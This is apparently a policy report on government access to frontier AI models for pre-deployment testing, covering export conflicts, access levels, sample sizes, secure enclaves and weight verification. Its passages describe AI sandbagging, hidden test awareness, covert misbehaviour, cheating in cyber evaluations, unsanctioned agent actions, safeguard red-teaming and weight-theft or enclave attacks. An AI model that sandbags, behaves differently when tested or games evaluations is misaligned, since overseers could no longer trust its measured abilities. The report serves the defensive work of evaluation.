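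*Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the US export order of June cut off ENISA, while companies such as Cisco kept an earlier preview version. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that an ENISA official had confirmed earlier that month that the agency had no active access, so ENISA probably lost an offer more than a working account. After Washington lifted the restrictions on 30 June, Mythos 5 was at first available only to approved American organisations.

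On 10 September Regnier confirmed that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* adds that ENISA may use it only for defence and did not get the newer version, Mythos 5.1. OpenAI was much quicker, giving ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

Anthropic gave ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access by agreement, after about 200 organisations had joined the programme. ENISA does not enforce the AI Act's rules on these models. These facts make it doubtful that the episode is an early example of the Act at work, as The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* presents it. The powers that began in August may have led Anthropic to grant access sooner, but the Commission has not said whether they did. No one has disclosed which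 configuration ENISA received, so outsiders cannot tell how much its results would reveal about the model's full abilities. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, concluded from the episode that the AI Office needs to be able to evaluate offensive cyber capabilities itself.

### Whether Britain should legislate

Narayan, the AI minister, told Parliament on 8 July 2026 that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. He defended the voluntary system by pointing out that AISI was receiving the recent main models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). By September that defence looked weaker, because Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI at the White House's request.

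A legal duty would have given Anthropic a stronger reason to refuse the White House's request than a contract could, because agreeing would have meant breaking British law. It would also bind all developers, so a company that cooperated would not lose time to rivals that refused.

The Mythos case gives some support to the argument against a statute. AISI tested the model months before ENISA did, without a statute, probably because it had worked with Anthropic for years. A developer might also respond to a demanding British law by launching late in Britain, which is a smaller market than the EU. A state that compels a company to hand over a model without its safeguards also takes on more of the blame if something goes wrong. In AISI's cyber tests in July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions across 10 of 122 runs, with the developers' cyber filters switched off.

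A British law would have to define what AISI tests, because a bare model can behave very differently from an agent with tools, passwords and internet access. The law would also need to apply before launch, which copying the EU Act would not achieve. Parliament could require a developer to give AISI access to a model for a set number of days before offering it in Britain. The developer would not need AISI's approval to launch.

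### When Brussels orders access and Washington forbids it

Suppose an American developer sells a model in the EU with its safeguards on. The scientific panel warns that the model could help attackers break into power grids, and the Commission orders the developer to provide the weights and a version with reduced safeguards within three weeks. The US government then bars the developer from giving foreign nationals access to either, under export rules that can treat such access as an export.

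The Commission is entitled to access, and Articles 91, 92 and 101 contain no exception for a developer whose own government forbids it. The American prohibition may be just as absolute. The June order applied even to Anthropic's foreign staff, so a similar order would also cover Commission officials. The developer cannot fully obey both the Commission and its own government, but it has several options.

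- Apply for an American licence and ask the Commission for more time. The Commission may extend a deadline if the developer makes a reasoned request before it expires.
- Offer what Washington still allows. That might be documents, test results or ordinary API access with the safeguards on. The Commission could also appoint American experts to test the model in the United States, since its July regulation sets no nationality requirement. Their report might itself need a licence before it could go to Brussels.
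- Refuse and contest the fine. The refusal would be intentional, but the Commission has to weigh its gravity and keep the fine proportionate. A developer that had sought a licence and handed over everything it lawfully could would have a reasonable case for a small fine or none. The Commission could reply that the company chose to sell in Europe and accepted European law when it did so.
- Leave the EU market, or never enter it. A developer that has not launched in Europe can avoid most of the problem this way, at the price of its European sales. Withdrawal does not wipe out an earlier refusal, because the Commission has five years in which to impose a fine.

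Most developers would probably obey American law over a conflicting foreign statute. A large company can pay a foreign fine, but breaking American export law can lead to criminal charges, and the people who run the company live in the United States.

A total ban might remove much of the conflict, as it did in June when Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 worldwide. The Commission has less reason to demand a test if no model is on sale in Europe. The conflict is worse if Washington allows European sales of the finished product but forbids access to the weights or the version without safeguards. Europeans would then be using a model that their regulator could not test properly, and the Commission would have to accept a weaker test or order the model off the market.

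## Choosing the level of access a test needs

A tester may lose very little by not having the model's weights. A simulated cyberattack, for example, needs only an account for sending requests to the model and a version that will not refuse them. A search for hidden goals, however, may need a view of the model's internal workings. Each further level of access exposes the developer to more risk, and some levels may require an American export licence, so a tester should ask for the lowest level that its test needs.

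Evaluators usually sort access into three bands. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and reads the answers. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings or limited ways to change it, and white-box access gives the tester nearly full access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) uses these bands to interpret the EU Code of Practice's call for "appropriate" access. It suggests black-box access for minor updates, grey-box for large jumps in ability, and white-box when the release decision depends on the result.

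The bands are too coarse for planning a test. For example, a model version with reduced safeguards counts as black-box access, like an ordinary account, although it is far more dangerous in the wrong hands. The six levels below separate such cases. On the developer's side, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the security risks of each kind of access as low, medium or high in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They consulted 39 experts, had support from Google, and call their ratings indicative.

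### From an ordinary account to the weights

An ordinary API account shows the tester what a customer will get. That is enough to check whether the safeguards hold against an outsider and how well the model does harmless work. It does not show what the model could do without its safeguards, and the limits on a commercial account may be too low for a statistically sound result. No feasible number of requests covers everything a user might type, so the findings depend heavily on the tester's skill. The developer's main worry is distillation, in which someone trains a rival model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of theft at this level of access as medium. Any paying customer could attempt distillation after launch, so a government tester adds little to the risk.

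With a reduced-safeguard version, a failure is much more likely to mean that the model lacks the ability. The tester can also run the same tasks with and without safeguards to measure the safeguards' effect. But the tester still sees only what its own prompts draw out, and some models may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. The results also don't show how hard it would be for an attacker to get past the public version's safeguards. The main risk for the developer is that a dishonest evaluator, or someone who steals an evaluator's password, uses the account to plan a real attack. The developer can at least close the account, and can monitor it unless it has agreed not to read the prompts (see the later section on protecting the tester's questions).

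The third level adds the model's raw reasoning and live signals from the safety filters. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the raw text helps a tester tell whether the model refused a task or was unable to do it. It also shows whether the model has written that it is probably being tested. The filters are separate models that score requests and answers. A tester who can see those scores learns at once whether a failed attempt came close to getting past the filters, not only that it failed.

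However, written reasoning is an incomplete record. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports that Anthropic found signs of its Mythos Preview model recognising a test far more often in the model's internal state (6.5%) than in its written reasoning (0.8%). Sharing raw reasoning or filter scores also carries risks for the developer. Raw reasoning is valuable to anyone distilling the model, and leaked scores would help people trying to get past the filters.

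A developer can also fine-tune a copy of the model on the tester's examples and let the tester query it, without handing over the weights. This shows what the model could do if someone stole it and fine-tuned it, or if a customer fine-tuned it through a service the developer sells. The tester has to keep the questions it scores out of the training examples, as the AI Security Institute does, or it will overestimate the model's abilities.

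Fine-tuning is also the best remedy for sandbagging so far. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study from AISI, one team built models that hid their abilities unless a prompt contained a password, and a second team tried to expose them. The models imitated weaker ones, which let them evade tests that relied on queries alone. But training each model on a single correct answer brought out its full ability. Fine-tuning may work less well on a model that underperforms because of its own reasoning rather than a password. The tester also needs a correct answer to train on, which it may not have for open-ended work.

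Hurel and colleagues consider the ability to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, and they rate its risks of tampering, loss of safeguards and misuse as high. The tampering rating seems too high for fine-tuning before launch, since the developer can train a separate copy and delete it afterwards. Misuse is a more serious worry, because the copy may be more dangerous than the original.

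Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it produces each word of its answer. Researchers train detectors called probes to recognise patterns in them, such as one that tends to accompany false statements. Researchers can also suppress a pattern and see whether the model behaves differently. When Anthropic suppressed patterns linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common. Probes can give misleading results. They showed promise in AISI's sandbagging study, but the team using them had trouble calibrating and checking them and did not fully trust the results. Access to activations can also help a skilled adversary work out how the developer built the model. To limit this risk, the developer can provide selected activations through an API or have the testers work on its premises.

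With the weights, a tester can do all of this without asking anyone, as often as its computers allow, and can repeat a test years later. But it still cannot test the filters, account bans and human reviewers that provide much of the public's protection, because they belong to the developer's service and not to the model. Sharing the weights also means the developer could permanently lose control of the model. In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full weights ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. A tester that asks for weights therefore has to show how it will protect them, which the next section covers.

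### Matching the level to the test

The table gives the lowest level at which each kind of test is likely to produce a result worth acting on.

| Test | Lowest level that suffices | What less access would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack ability | Reduced-safeguard version through an API, with a large usage allowance | Abilities hidden behind refusals |
| Help with biological weapons | Reduced-safeguard version; fine-tuning as well if thieves or customers could retrain the model | Abilities hidden behind refusals, or that further training would bring out |
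| Safeguard strength, quick check | Ordinary API, with the launch safeguards on | Everything: without access there is no test |
| Safeguard strength, thorough search | Reduced-safeguard version, visible reasoning and live filter signals | Flaws that an outsider would take much longer to find |
| Sandbagging | Fine-tuning through the developer | Models that imitate a weaker model |
| Hidden goals | Internal activations, with raw reasoning and fine-tuning | Test awareness that the model does not write down |

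Documents from the developer can sometimes make deeper access unnecessary. If the developer shares the standing instructions it gives the model, the tester may find that a refusal came from those instructions rather than a lack of ability. A list of the tools the model will have at launch is just as useful, because tools can improve performance considerably without any change to the model. Even a yes-or-no answer from the developer helps. Charnock and colleagues report that METR, a research non-profit that tests models, obtained a statement from OpenAI that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results.

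Deep access is less useful if the tester has no time to use it. A team with one week can run its existing question sets on a reduced-safeguard version, but will struggle to prepare training examples or to build and check probes. If the developer won't move its launch date, the tester should generally give up deeper access and ask for more usage at a lower level.

### Whether deeper access finds more

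*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) argued that testers cannot properly audit a model only by querying it from outside. Hurel and colleagues summarise two of the paper's reasons. Testers can try only a limited number of inputs, and their own assumptions shape which ones they try. Testers who do not know how the developer built the model may also misjudge why an input led to an output. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) then called for controlled access to model internals and to the history of the training data. Both papers mainly argued about what deeper access should reveal, and governments and developers have since published some results.

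AISI and CAISI's work with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025 is the fullest public example. In May of that year AISI began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. As OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes, the company supplied:

- unreleased prototypes of its safeguards
- versions of its models with some protections removed
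- its internal policy on biological misuse
- the reasoning of the models that monitor for misuse
- the means to switch off particular protections, so that testers could examine the others separately.

OpenAI also stopped its systems from banning AISI's accounts. The two teams met roughly weekly until GPT-5 came out in August, and OpenAI built special configurations when AISI's results suggested they were needed. AISI produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering fixes, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of its filters. OpenAI did not publish how long these fixes took.

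CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. In some circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on websites the user had logged into. CAISI first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then developed an attack that succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

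Anthropic gave the two institutes versions of its models ranging from unprotected to fully safeguarded. It also supplied early versions of its filters, live filter scores and documents on known weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), testers found several kinds of weakness before and after launch. Anthropic restructured its safeguards in response to one of them, because a patch would have addressed only that attack. It did not say how many weaknesses the testers found or how long repairs took.

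Both companies concluded that deeper access had helped. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* credits non-public tools and details of the safeguards, and NIST has confirmed that CAISI's work led to concrete security improvements. But nobody had an equally skilled second team attack the same safeguards from an ordinary account for comparison. Besides deep access, the testers had months to work, expert staff and engineers on call, and any of these could account for some of the findings. CAISI's result is even weaker evidence that deeper access helped, because its team attacked the released product. Early access had helped the team understand how the system worked, but a very good outsider might have found the same flaws.

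Counting AISI's findings may also overstate how much some of them matter in practice. OpenAI says that malicious users without AISI's access and expertise would have found certain failures much harder to discover. By the end of testing, developing an attack that worked on the whole system took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned the attacker before the attack was finished. But AISI has only a few weeks before launch to look for flaws that criminals can spend years looking for, and deep access partly makes up for the shortage of time.

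The evidence is better for hidden goals, because researchers have changed one thing at a time. In one experiment, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deception, edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. Removing remarks about being in a test raised the rate of covert misbehaviour from 13.2% to 24.2%, and adding such remarks lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. A tester who could only send prompts and read answers would have seen the 13.2% rate and could not have discovered the 24.2% rate.

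Apollo Research concludes that evaluators looking for hidden goals should get activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect sandbagging or test awareness. Apollo runs such tests as a business and would benefit from this rule. A cheaper approach is to make the test more realistic. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated deployments that none of the tested models could reliably distinguish from real ones. This could reduce the need for activations, though the paper lists test awareness among the remaining limitations. Realism is also hard to achieve. In April 2026, an open-source agent that AISI put in one of its isolated test environments identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite AISI's countermeasures.

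### How many attempts a test needs

A developer can grant exactly the right kind of access and still defeat the test by limiting how much the tester may use it. Suppose a model does something dangerous with probability *p* each time the tester runs a task, and each run is independent of the others. The chance of never seeing the behaviour in *n* attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs this to be no more than 0.05, so:

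*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

To have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour at least once, a tester needs 299 attempts if it occurs in 1% of attempts, 29 if it occurs in 10%, and 2,995 if it occurs in 0.1%. Dividing three by the rate gives approximately the number needed.

A one-in-a-hundred success rate can still matter, because an attacker who tries the same thing against 300 companies can expect about three successes.

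The same formula shows that a short run of failures proves little. If a model fails all ten attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%. At any higher rate, ten attempts would produce at least one success more than 95% of the time. These figures apply to the task and prompts the tester used, and a better prompt might succeed far more often.

For example, AISI's cyber test "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to complete takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then completed it in 2 of 10. In June, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian, cited the two results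 in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* as evidence that Anthropic's model was only slightly better.

The results cannot support even that modest claim. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%, and with 2 in 10 it runs from about 3% to 56%. The two models had five successes between them, so three and two is the most even split possible. If the true rates really were 30% and 20%, AISI would have needed roughly 290 attempts with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

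Later results support this. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave GPT-5.5's score as 3 of 10, which eliminates the gap. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, but two models that each succeed 45% of the time would differ by at least this much in about a quarter of such comparisons. The newer version was also the first model to finish AISI's second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. Together, the results make a real improvement likely and are a good reason for testers to insist on the version that will go on sale.

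Ten attempts were enough to show that both models could complete the whole attack at least some of the time, but fewer might not have been. If GPT-5.5's true success rate is 20%, a tester limited to three attempts had a 51% chance of seeing no success, and even with ten attempts the chance was 11%. AISI also learned more from each run by counting the steps completed. Mythos Preview averaged 22 of the 32 steps in its first test and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16, a difference that a count of complete takeovers would have shown less clearly.

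These successes are limited evidence about real attacks, because the simulated network had no active defenders and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. Testers should also read the record of each successful run to check that it is genuine before counting it, since AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

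Usage limits turn these numbers into days. Models read and write text in fragments called tokens, and AISI allowed up to 100 million of them for each attempt at the simulation. Suppose a developer limits the tester to one million tokens a minute and every attempt uses its full allowance:

| Attempts | Tokens | Time at one million a minute | Highest true rate compatible with no successes |
|---|---|---|---|
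| 10 | 1 billion | 17 hours | 26% |
| 100 | 10 billion | 7 days | 3% |
| 299 | 29.9 billion | 21 days | 1% |

AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, according to Charnock and colleagues. At this speed, AISI could not have completed 100 attempts in that time, even if it had tested nothing else. The EU's Code of Practice treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, which would be just enough for 299 attempts. Running many attempts at once doesn't help, because the limit applies to the whole account.

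Shortening each attempt would save tokens but understate the model's ability. In AISI's simulation, Mythos Preview was still improving as it approached the 100-million-token cap. A tester with a fixed allowance therefore has to choose between a few long attempts, which better show whether the model can do something at all, and many short ones, which give a steadier estimate of how often it succeeds at easier tasks. AISI has released a tool, optstop, that helps by continuing tests whose results are uncertain and stopping those whose results are already precise enough. The access agreement should state the allowance in tokens, per minute and in total. A limit on requests is hard to plan around, since one request may use a hundred tokens or a hundred thousand.

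### When a tester can do without the weights

Developers can reply that assessors can answer most national-security questions without the weights. The closest published statement of their position is *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) by the Frontier Model Forum, the leading developers' industry body. The Forum recommends giving assessors only the information they need and protecting the weights. It says that a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough for assessors who bring their own methods, and that a version with limited safety training may help.

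Most tests of cyber and biological ability don't require access to the model's weights. The tester wants to know what someone could do with the model's answers, and it can get those through an API. Safeguards can also be tested without the weights. The institutes found serious flaws in 2025, although the lists of what OpenAI and Anthropic supplied include neither weights nor activations. A tester worried about theft of the weights can usually have the developer fine-tune a copy, which comes close to what a thief would do.

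The reply is weaker for hidden goals, but even there the tester mostly needs access to activations and the ability to suppress patterns in them, which a developer can provide from its own servers. Apollo Research reasonably suggests that outside evaluators should get an equivalent of any tool the developer's own staff used to test the model, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it. A foreign tester can often find out which tools to request by reading the safety reports that developers publish with their models.

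A tester will find it hard to do without the model's weights if it does not trust the developer to serve the right model, or cannot let the developer see the test questions. If the questions come from secret intelligence about a weapons programme, the developer's promise not to look at them may not be enough. The tester then needs to run the model where the developer cannot watch, either on the tester's own machines or in an enclave that both sides trust.

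## Testing model weights in a secure enclave or on the tester's machines

A tester that needs some control over the machine running the model can get it in four ways. The tester's staff can work at the developer's site. The developer can load the weights into a secure enclave in another company's cloud, or send them to a government data centre. Or the weights can stay on the developer's machines while the tester sends in a test encrypted so that only an enclave there can open it.

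| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | Who can stop the run | What a dishonest developer could do | What a dishonest tester could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the developer's site | Developer | Developer | Read the questions; run a different model | Memorise or photograph trade secrets |
| Enclave in a neutral cloud | Each side holds its own until the enclave passes a check | Whoever started the enclave; the cloud company | Load the wrong weights; hide code that leaks the questions | Hide pieces of the weights in the results |
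| Government data centre | Tester | Tester | Send the wrong weights | Keep, alter or use the model |
| Sealed test sent to the weights | Developer for the weights, tester for the test | Developer | Load the wrong weights; attack its own machine to read the questions | Hide pieces of the weights in the results |

On-site testing is the easiest to arrange because the weights don't move. It resembles the way some governments inspect foreign suppliers' source code at dedicated centres. Testers can use internal tools that the developer would not offer over a network, and they can get a quick answer from an engineer when something breaks. By September 2026 the main companies had committed to giving outside evaluators access to their operations, according to Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). However, "operations" could mean offices and documents more than weights.

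But visiting testers still have to trust the developer in many ways. Any program they bring to check which model is loaded runs on the developer's machine, so the developer could falsify the result. The developer worries about what visitors will learn. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away valuable know-how. Visitors should expect an escort. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to guard models against the most capable states, would let only staff with the highest clearance enter secure areas unescorted, and even they would have to work in pairs. The testers' nationality can also matter under export law.

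When the weights are tested in a government data centre, the developer has to trust the tester. The tester can run any test unobserved, and the developer cannot check whether it deleted the weights afterwards or passed a copy to an intelligence agency. Sending weights to a foreign government is also an export, which may need a licence.

### How an enclave works

Enclaves are meant to let both sides keep their secrets. They run on processors from companies such as Intel, AMD and NVIDIA that have special security features. The procedure in *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) goes roughly as follows.

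1. The chip maker builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to sign reports, and the maker publishes certificates so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. One party starts the enclave. The chip creates a new key and encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, so the cloud company's staff would see only scrambled data.
3. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the software. The chip signs the list of fingerprints. The signed list is the attestation.
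4. The developer and the tester each check the attestation. They confirm that the signature is genuine, that the report is fresh, and that the fingerprints match the software they agreed on. Ideally, either side can rebuild that software from public source code to work out which fingerprints to expect.
5. Only then do they release their secrets. The developer sends the weights and the tester sends the questions, over encrypted connections that end inside the enclave. If encrypted copies are already on the machine, each side sends just the key.
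6. Both sides approve the code that will run. Either may black out parts that contain trade secrets, as long as a program confirms that the hidden parts use only functions from an agreed list, none of which can send data out.
7. The enclave runs the test and releases the agreed output to the agreed people. The output might be a table of scores or the model's full answers.
8. The enclave shuts down and the memory key is gone, so nobody can read anything left in memory.

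The party that started the enclave can switch it off but has no other special power over it. A developer that started the enclave could therefore end a test that was going badly, so the access agreement should treat an unexplained shutdown as a refusal of access.

### What the pilots achieved

AISI, Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried the procedure in 2024 with harmless stand-ins. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, reports that GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, replaced an Anthropic model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced AISI's questions. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. People spent the rest writing, reading and approving code, which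 would take much longer for a real test.

The first pilot with real secrets came two years later. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) announced it for Google on 27 August in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* and suggested that the method would suit sensitive tests by government bodies. The model was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small commercial model Google had released the year before. AVERI, a non-profit that studies AI auditing, tested it with unused questions from AILuminate, a safety benchmark owned by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own private questions about content that would be harmful in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the questions or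 the answers.

The technical report does not include the model's size or scores. The AVERI test used a single NVIDIA H100, a chip whose 80 GB of memory can hold at most 80 billion weights at one byte each. The report puts the slowdown from running in an enclave at less than 5%, but this is NVIDIA's figure from 2023, not a measurement from the pilot.

The pilot also lacked some of the protections described above. Google could not remove all of its proprietary code from the software that ran the model, so AVERI knowingly went ahead without being able to inspect all of the software or confirm that the hidden parts used only approved functions. Outsiders could not fully rebuild Google's system software to check its fingerprints, because each build uses private signing keys. Google's services also signed and verified the attestation. Because Google owned both the model and the cloud, the arrangement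 was closer to sending the developer a sealed test than to testing in a neutral cloud.

A tester using this set-up still has to trust Google to some extent. That is probably acceptable for a safety benchmark, where the main fear is that questions will leak into training data by accident, but it would be much harder to accept for questions drawn from secret intelligence.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) argued that OpenMined's software had made routine outside audits feasible. The pilot came eighteen months later and used one small model, so routine audits still seem some time away. Trask and colleagues consider legal agreements and code review a bigger obstacle than computing cost. NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect both sides, and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

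### Where an enclave can fail

In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, in which someone with physical access attaches a device to a computer's memory and extracts secrets from an enclave. Both attacks work because current enclaves encrypt the same data at the same memory address in the same way every time, which leaves patterns in the encrypted data. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that a fix requires changes to the chips. Until those changes are made, the best defence is to keep the computers in a well-guarded building.

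An enclave's security therefore depends heavily on who controls the building. An enclave in the developer's data centre gives the tester's questions the least protection from the developer. If the enclave is in a government data centre, the government could attack the machine to get the weights. The best argument for a neutral cloud is that neither side can touch the hardware. But truly neutral clouds are hard to find, because Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft has invested in OpenAI.

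Some attacks don't need physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers used software alone to extract the root secret from one generation of AMD processors. Someone with that secret could forge an attestation and pass off an ordinary computer as an enclave. A tester can require up-to-date firmware (the chip's built-in software) and check the version in the attestation, but a forged attestation can show any version. The tester should therefore also exclude chip generations that researchers have broken in this way.

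Large models run mostly on graphics processors, which add further problems. NVIDIA's enclave technology depends on an enclave in the computer's main processor, which controls the graphics chip, so it shares that processor's weaknesses, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025). Thiergart and colleagues find a similar dependence in NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips and add that manufacturers don't claim their commercial products can withstand physical attack. They also warn that current chips can't stop someone from combining several approved operations to leak data. A list of approved functions therefore gives less protection, because each function may be harmless by itself.

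Even if nobody finds a new flaw, both sides have to trust the chip maker and the cloud company not to work together against them. When a foreign government tests an American model, both companies are likely to be American, and the US government could in principle order them both to cooperate with it. A foreign tester should therefore keep its most secret questions out of any enclave that depends on American companies, unless it is willing to let the US government see them.

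### Copying a trillion weights

A model with a trillion weights, each stored in one byte, would take up 1 terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. At 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, a thief could copy it in about 13 minutes. If the only connection out of the building carried 1 megabit per second, copying it would take about 93 days, which would give guards and monitoring software far longer to detect the theft.

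Such a limit would barely affect most tests. A token is about four bytes of text, so a model that handles a million tokens a minute, the rate assumed in the previous section, produces at most about half a megabit per second. Internal activations need far more bandwidth. If one layer of the model produces 16,000 numbers for each token, at two bytes each, a 1-megabit-per-second connection can carry that layer's activations for only about four tokens a second. Researchers who study activations would have to analyze them where the model runs and send out only their conclusions.

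The developer should limit the total data transferred as well as the speed. In a three-week test, a connection running constantly at 1 megabit per second could carry 227 GB, almost a quarter of the weights file. A thief could also compress the weights to half a byte each, which would degrade the model somewhat but halve the copying time. If the enclave grades the answers itself and releases only scores and a sample of transcripts, a few gigabytes should be plenty.

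The limit on outgoing traffic should be built into the hardware, because an intruder who takes control of a computer can change its software settings. Thiergart and colleagues want a physical limit, with larger transfers made on encrypted drives. Some experts interviewed for RAND (2024) thought limits on output extremely useful, while others thought them ineffective and too disruptive to legitimate work. Disruption is a reasonable objection for a company that trains models across several sites, but a weak one for a test that produces only text. However, no network limit will stop someone from walking out with a portable drive, which can easily hold a terabyte.

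In the same example, thirteen H100s could just hold the weights, but the model also needs memory for the text it is processing. H100s usually come in servers of eight, so the tester would need two servers, with 1,280 GB of memory in total. One server with eight newer chips of about 180 GB each would also be enough. Either setup is a rough minimum for running the model at all, and processing a million tokens a minute would probably take several times as much hardware.

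A government can buy or rent this equipment, but turning it into a secure enclave is harder. The 2026 pilot needed only one graphics chip, and its organisers describe confidential computing across large clusters as the next step. After the 2024 pilot, Trask and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between many chips could reveal information about the model. A government that wants to test the largest models in an enclave should expect to pay for some of this engineering itself.

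### Whether a government site would be safer

RAND sorts the security of model weights into five levels, according to the attackers a site can probably keep out:

- SL1: amateurs
- SL2: professional hackers making opportunistic attacks
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- SL4: the standard operations of leading cyber-capable institutions, such as intelligence agencies
- SL5: the top-priority operations of the most capable of those institutions.

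Companies do not say publicly which security level they have reached, according to a speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research non-profit FAR.AI. The speaker added that some developers still keep weights on researchers' laptops. Probably no developer has reached SL5 yet, since RAND considered it unachievable in 2024 and Thiergart and colleagues are trying to make it achievable by 2028 or 2029.

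A government site can keep its copy of the weights off the internet, which is a big advantage. RAND doubted that off-the-shelf products could defend an internet-connected system against a determined state, and a developer has to connect its models to the internet to sell them. Some governments also already have guarded buildings and vetted staff. At SL5, RAND asks for protection equivalent to that for top-secret American intelligence, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet their staff thoroughly enough without government help.

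But governments lose secrets too. RAND lists several American intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite spending heavily on security. The advantage also disappears if the model has internet access during the test, as it did in the AI Security Institute (AISI) cyber tests that went wrong in 2026. AISI needed several of its teams and help from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, to do the repair work. A developer could reasonably ask to see the results of that work before sending any weights.

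Even a very secure government site adds to the total risk of theft, because the developer keeps its own copy. Suppose the weights have a 10% chance of being stolen from the developer this year and a 2% chance of being stolen from the government. If the two risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − (0.90 × 0.98), or 11.8%, which is higher than the developer's 10% alone even though the government site is five times safer. RAND lists less secure extra copies among the ways that thieves get hold of weights. A government that asks for a copy therefore has to show that its own site adds little risk, which it cannot do by pointing out flaws in the developer's security. It can reduce the added risk by holding the weights only for the weeks of the test, in an enclave, on a network with no outside connection.

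There is little public evidence on whether any government has received the weights of a leading closed model for testing, and a government that had received them might well keep that secret. The British, American, Japanese and Australian agreements with developers, as far as they are public, do not mention such a transfer. CAISI's agreements of May 2026 support testing in classified environments, which could involve weights on government machines, but the announcement does not mention this. Trask and colleagues know of no outside evaluator that has received unencrypted weights of a leading model to protect a benchmark. They write that many evaluators, mostly people who work very closely with the developer, do get direct access to weights for other high-stakes tests.

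### Checking that the released model is the one tested

A tester that has examined one set of weights needs to know whether the public will get the same ones. The basic tool is a fingerprint, or hash, which is also used to check software. A standard algorithm turns a terabyte of weights into a string of 64 characters. Changing a single weight changes the string completely, and nobody has a practical way to make a different file with the same string. The tester can keep the string without learning anything useful about the weights.

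The enclave should compute the fingerprint from the weights it loads, because a fingerprint supplied by the developer does not prove which weights were tested. The chip can then sign a record of the fingerprint, date, settings and scores. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes publishing such records in a public registry so that users can check that they are using the model that passed the audit.

That check works after launch only if the developer's commercial servers also run in enclaves and report the fingerprint of the weights they are using. Otherwise the tester knows which model it tested but must rely on the developer to say which one is on sale. A signed statement from a senior executive is useful in that case, because a false one could have legal consequences. *Double Blind Evals* does not describe any check that the Gemini weights in the enclave matched those on Google's public service.

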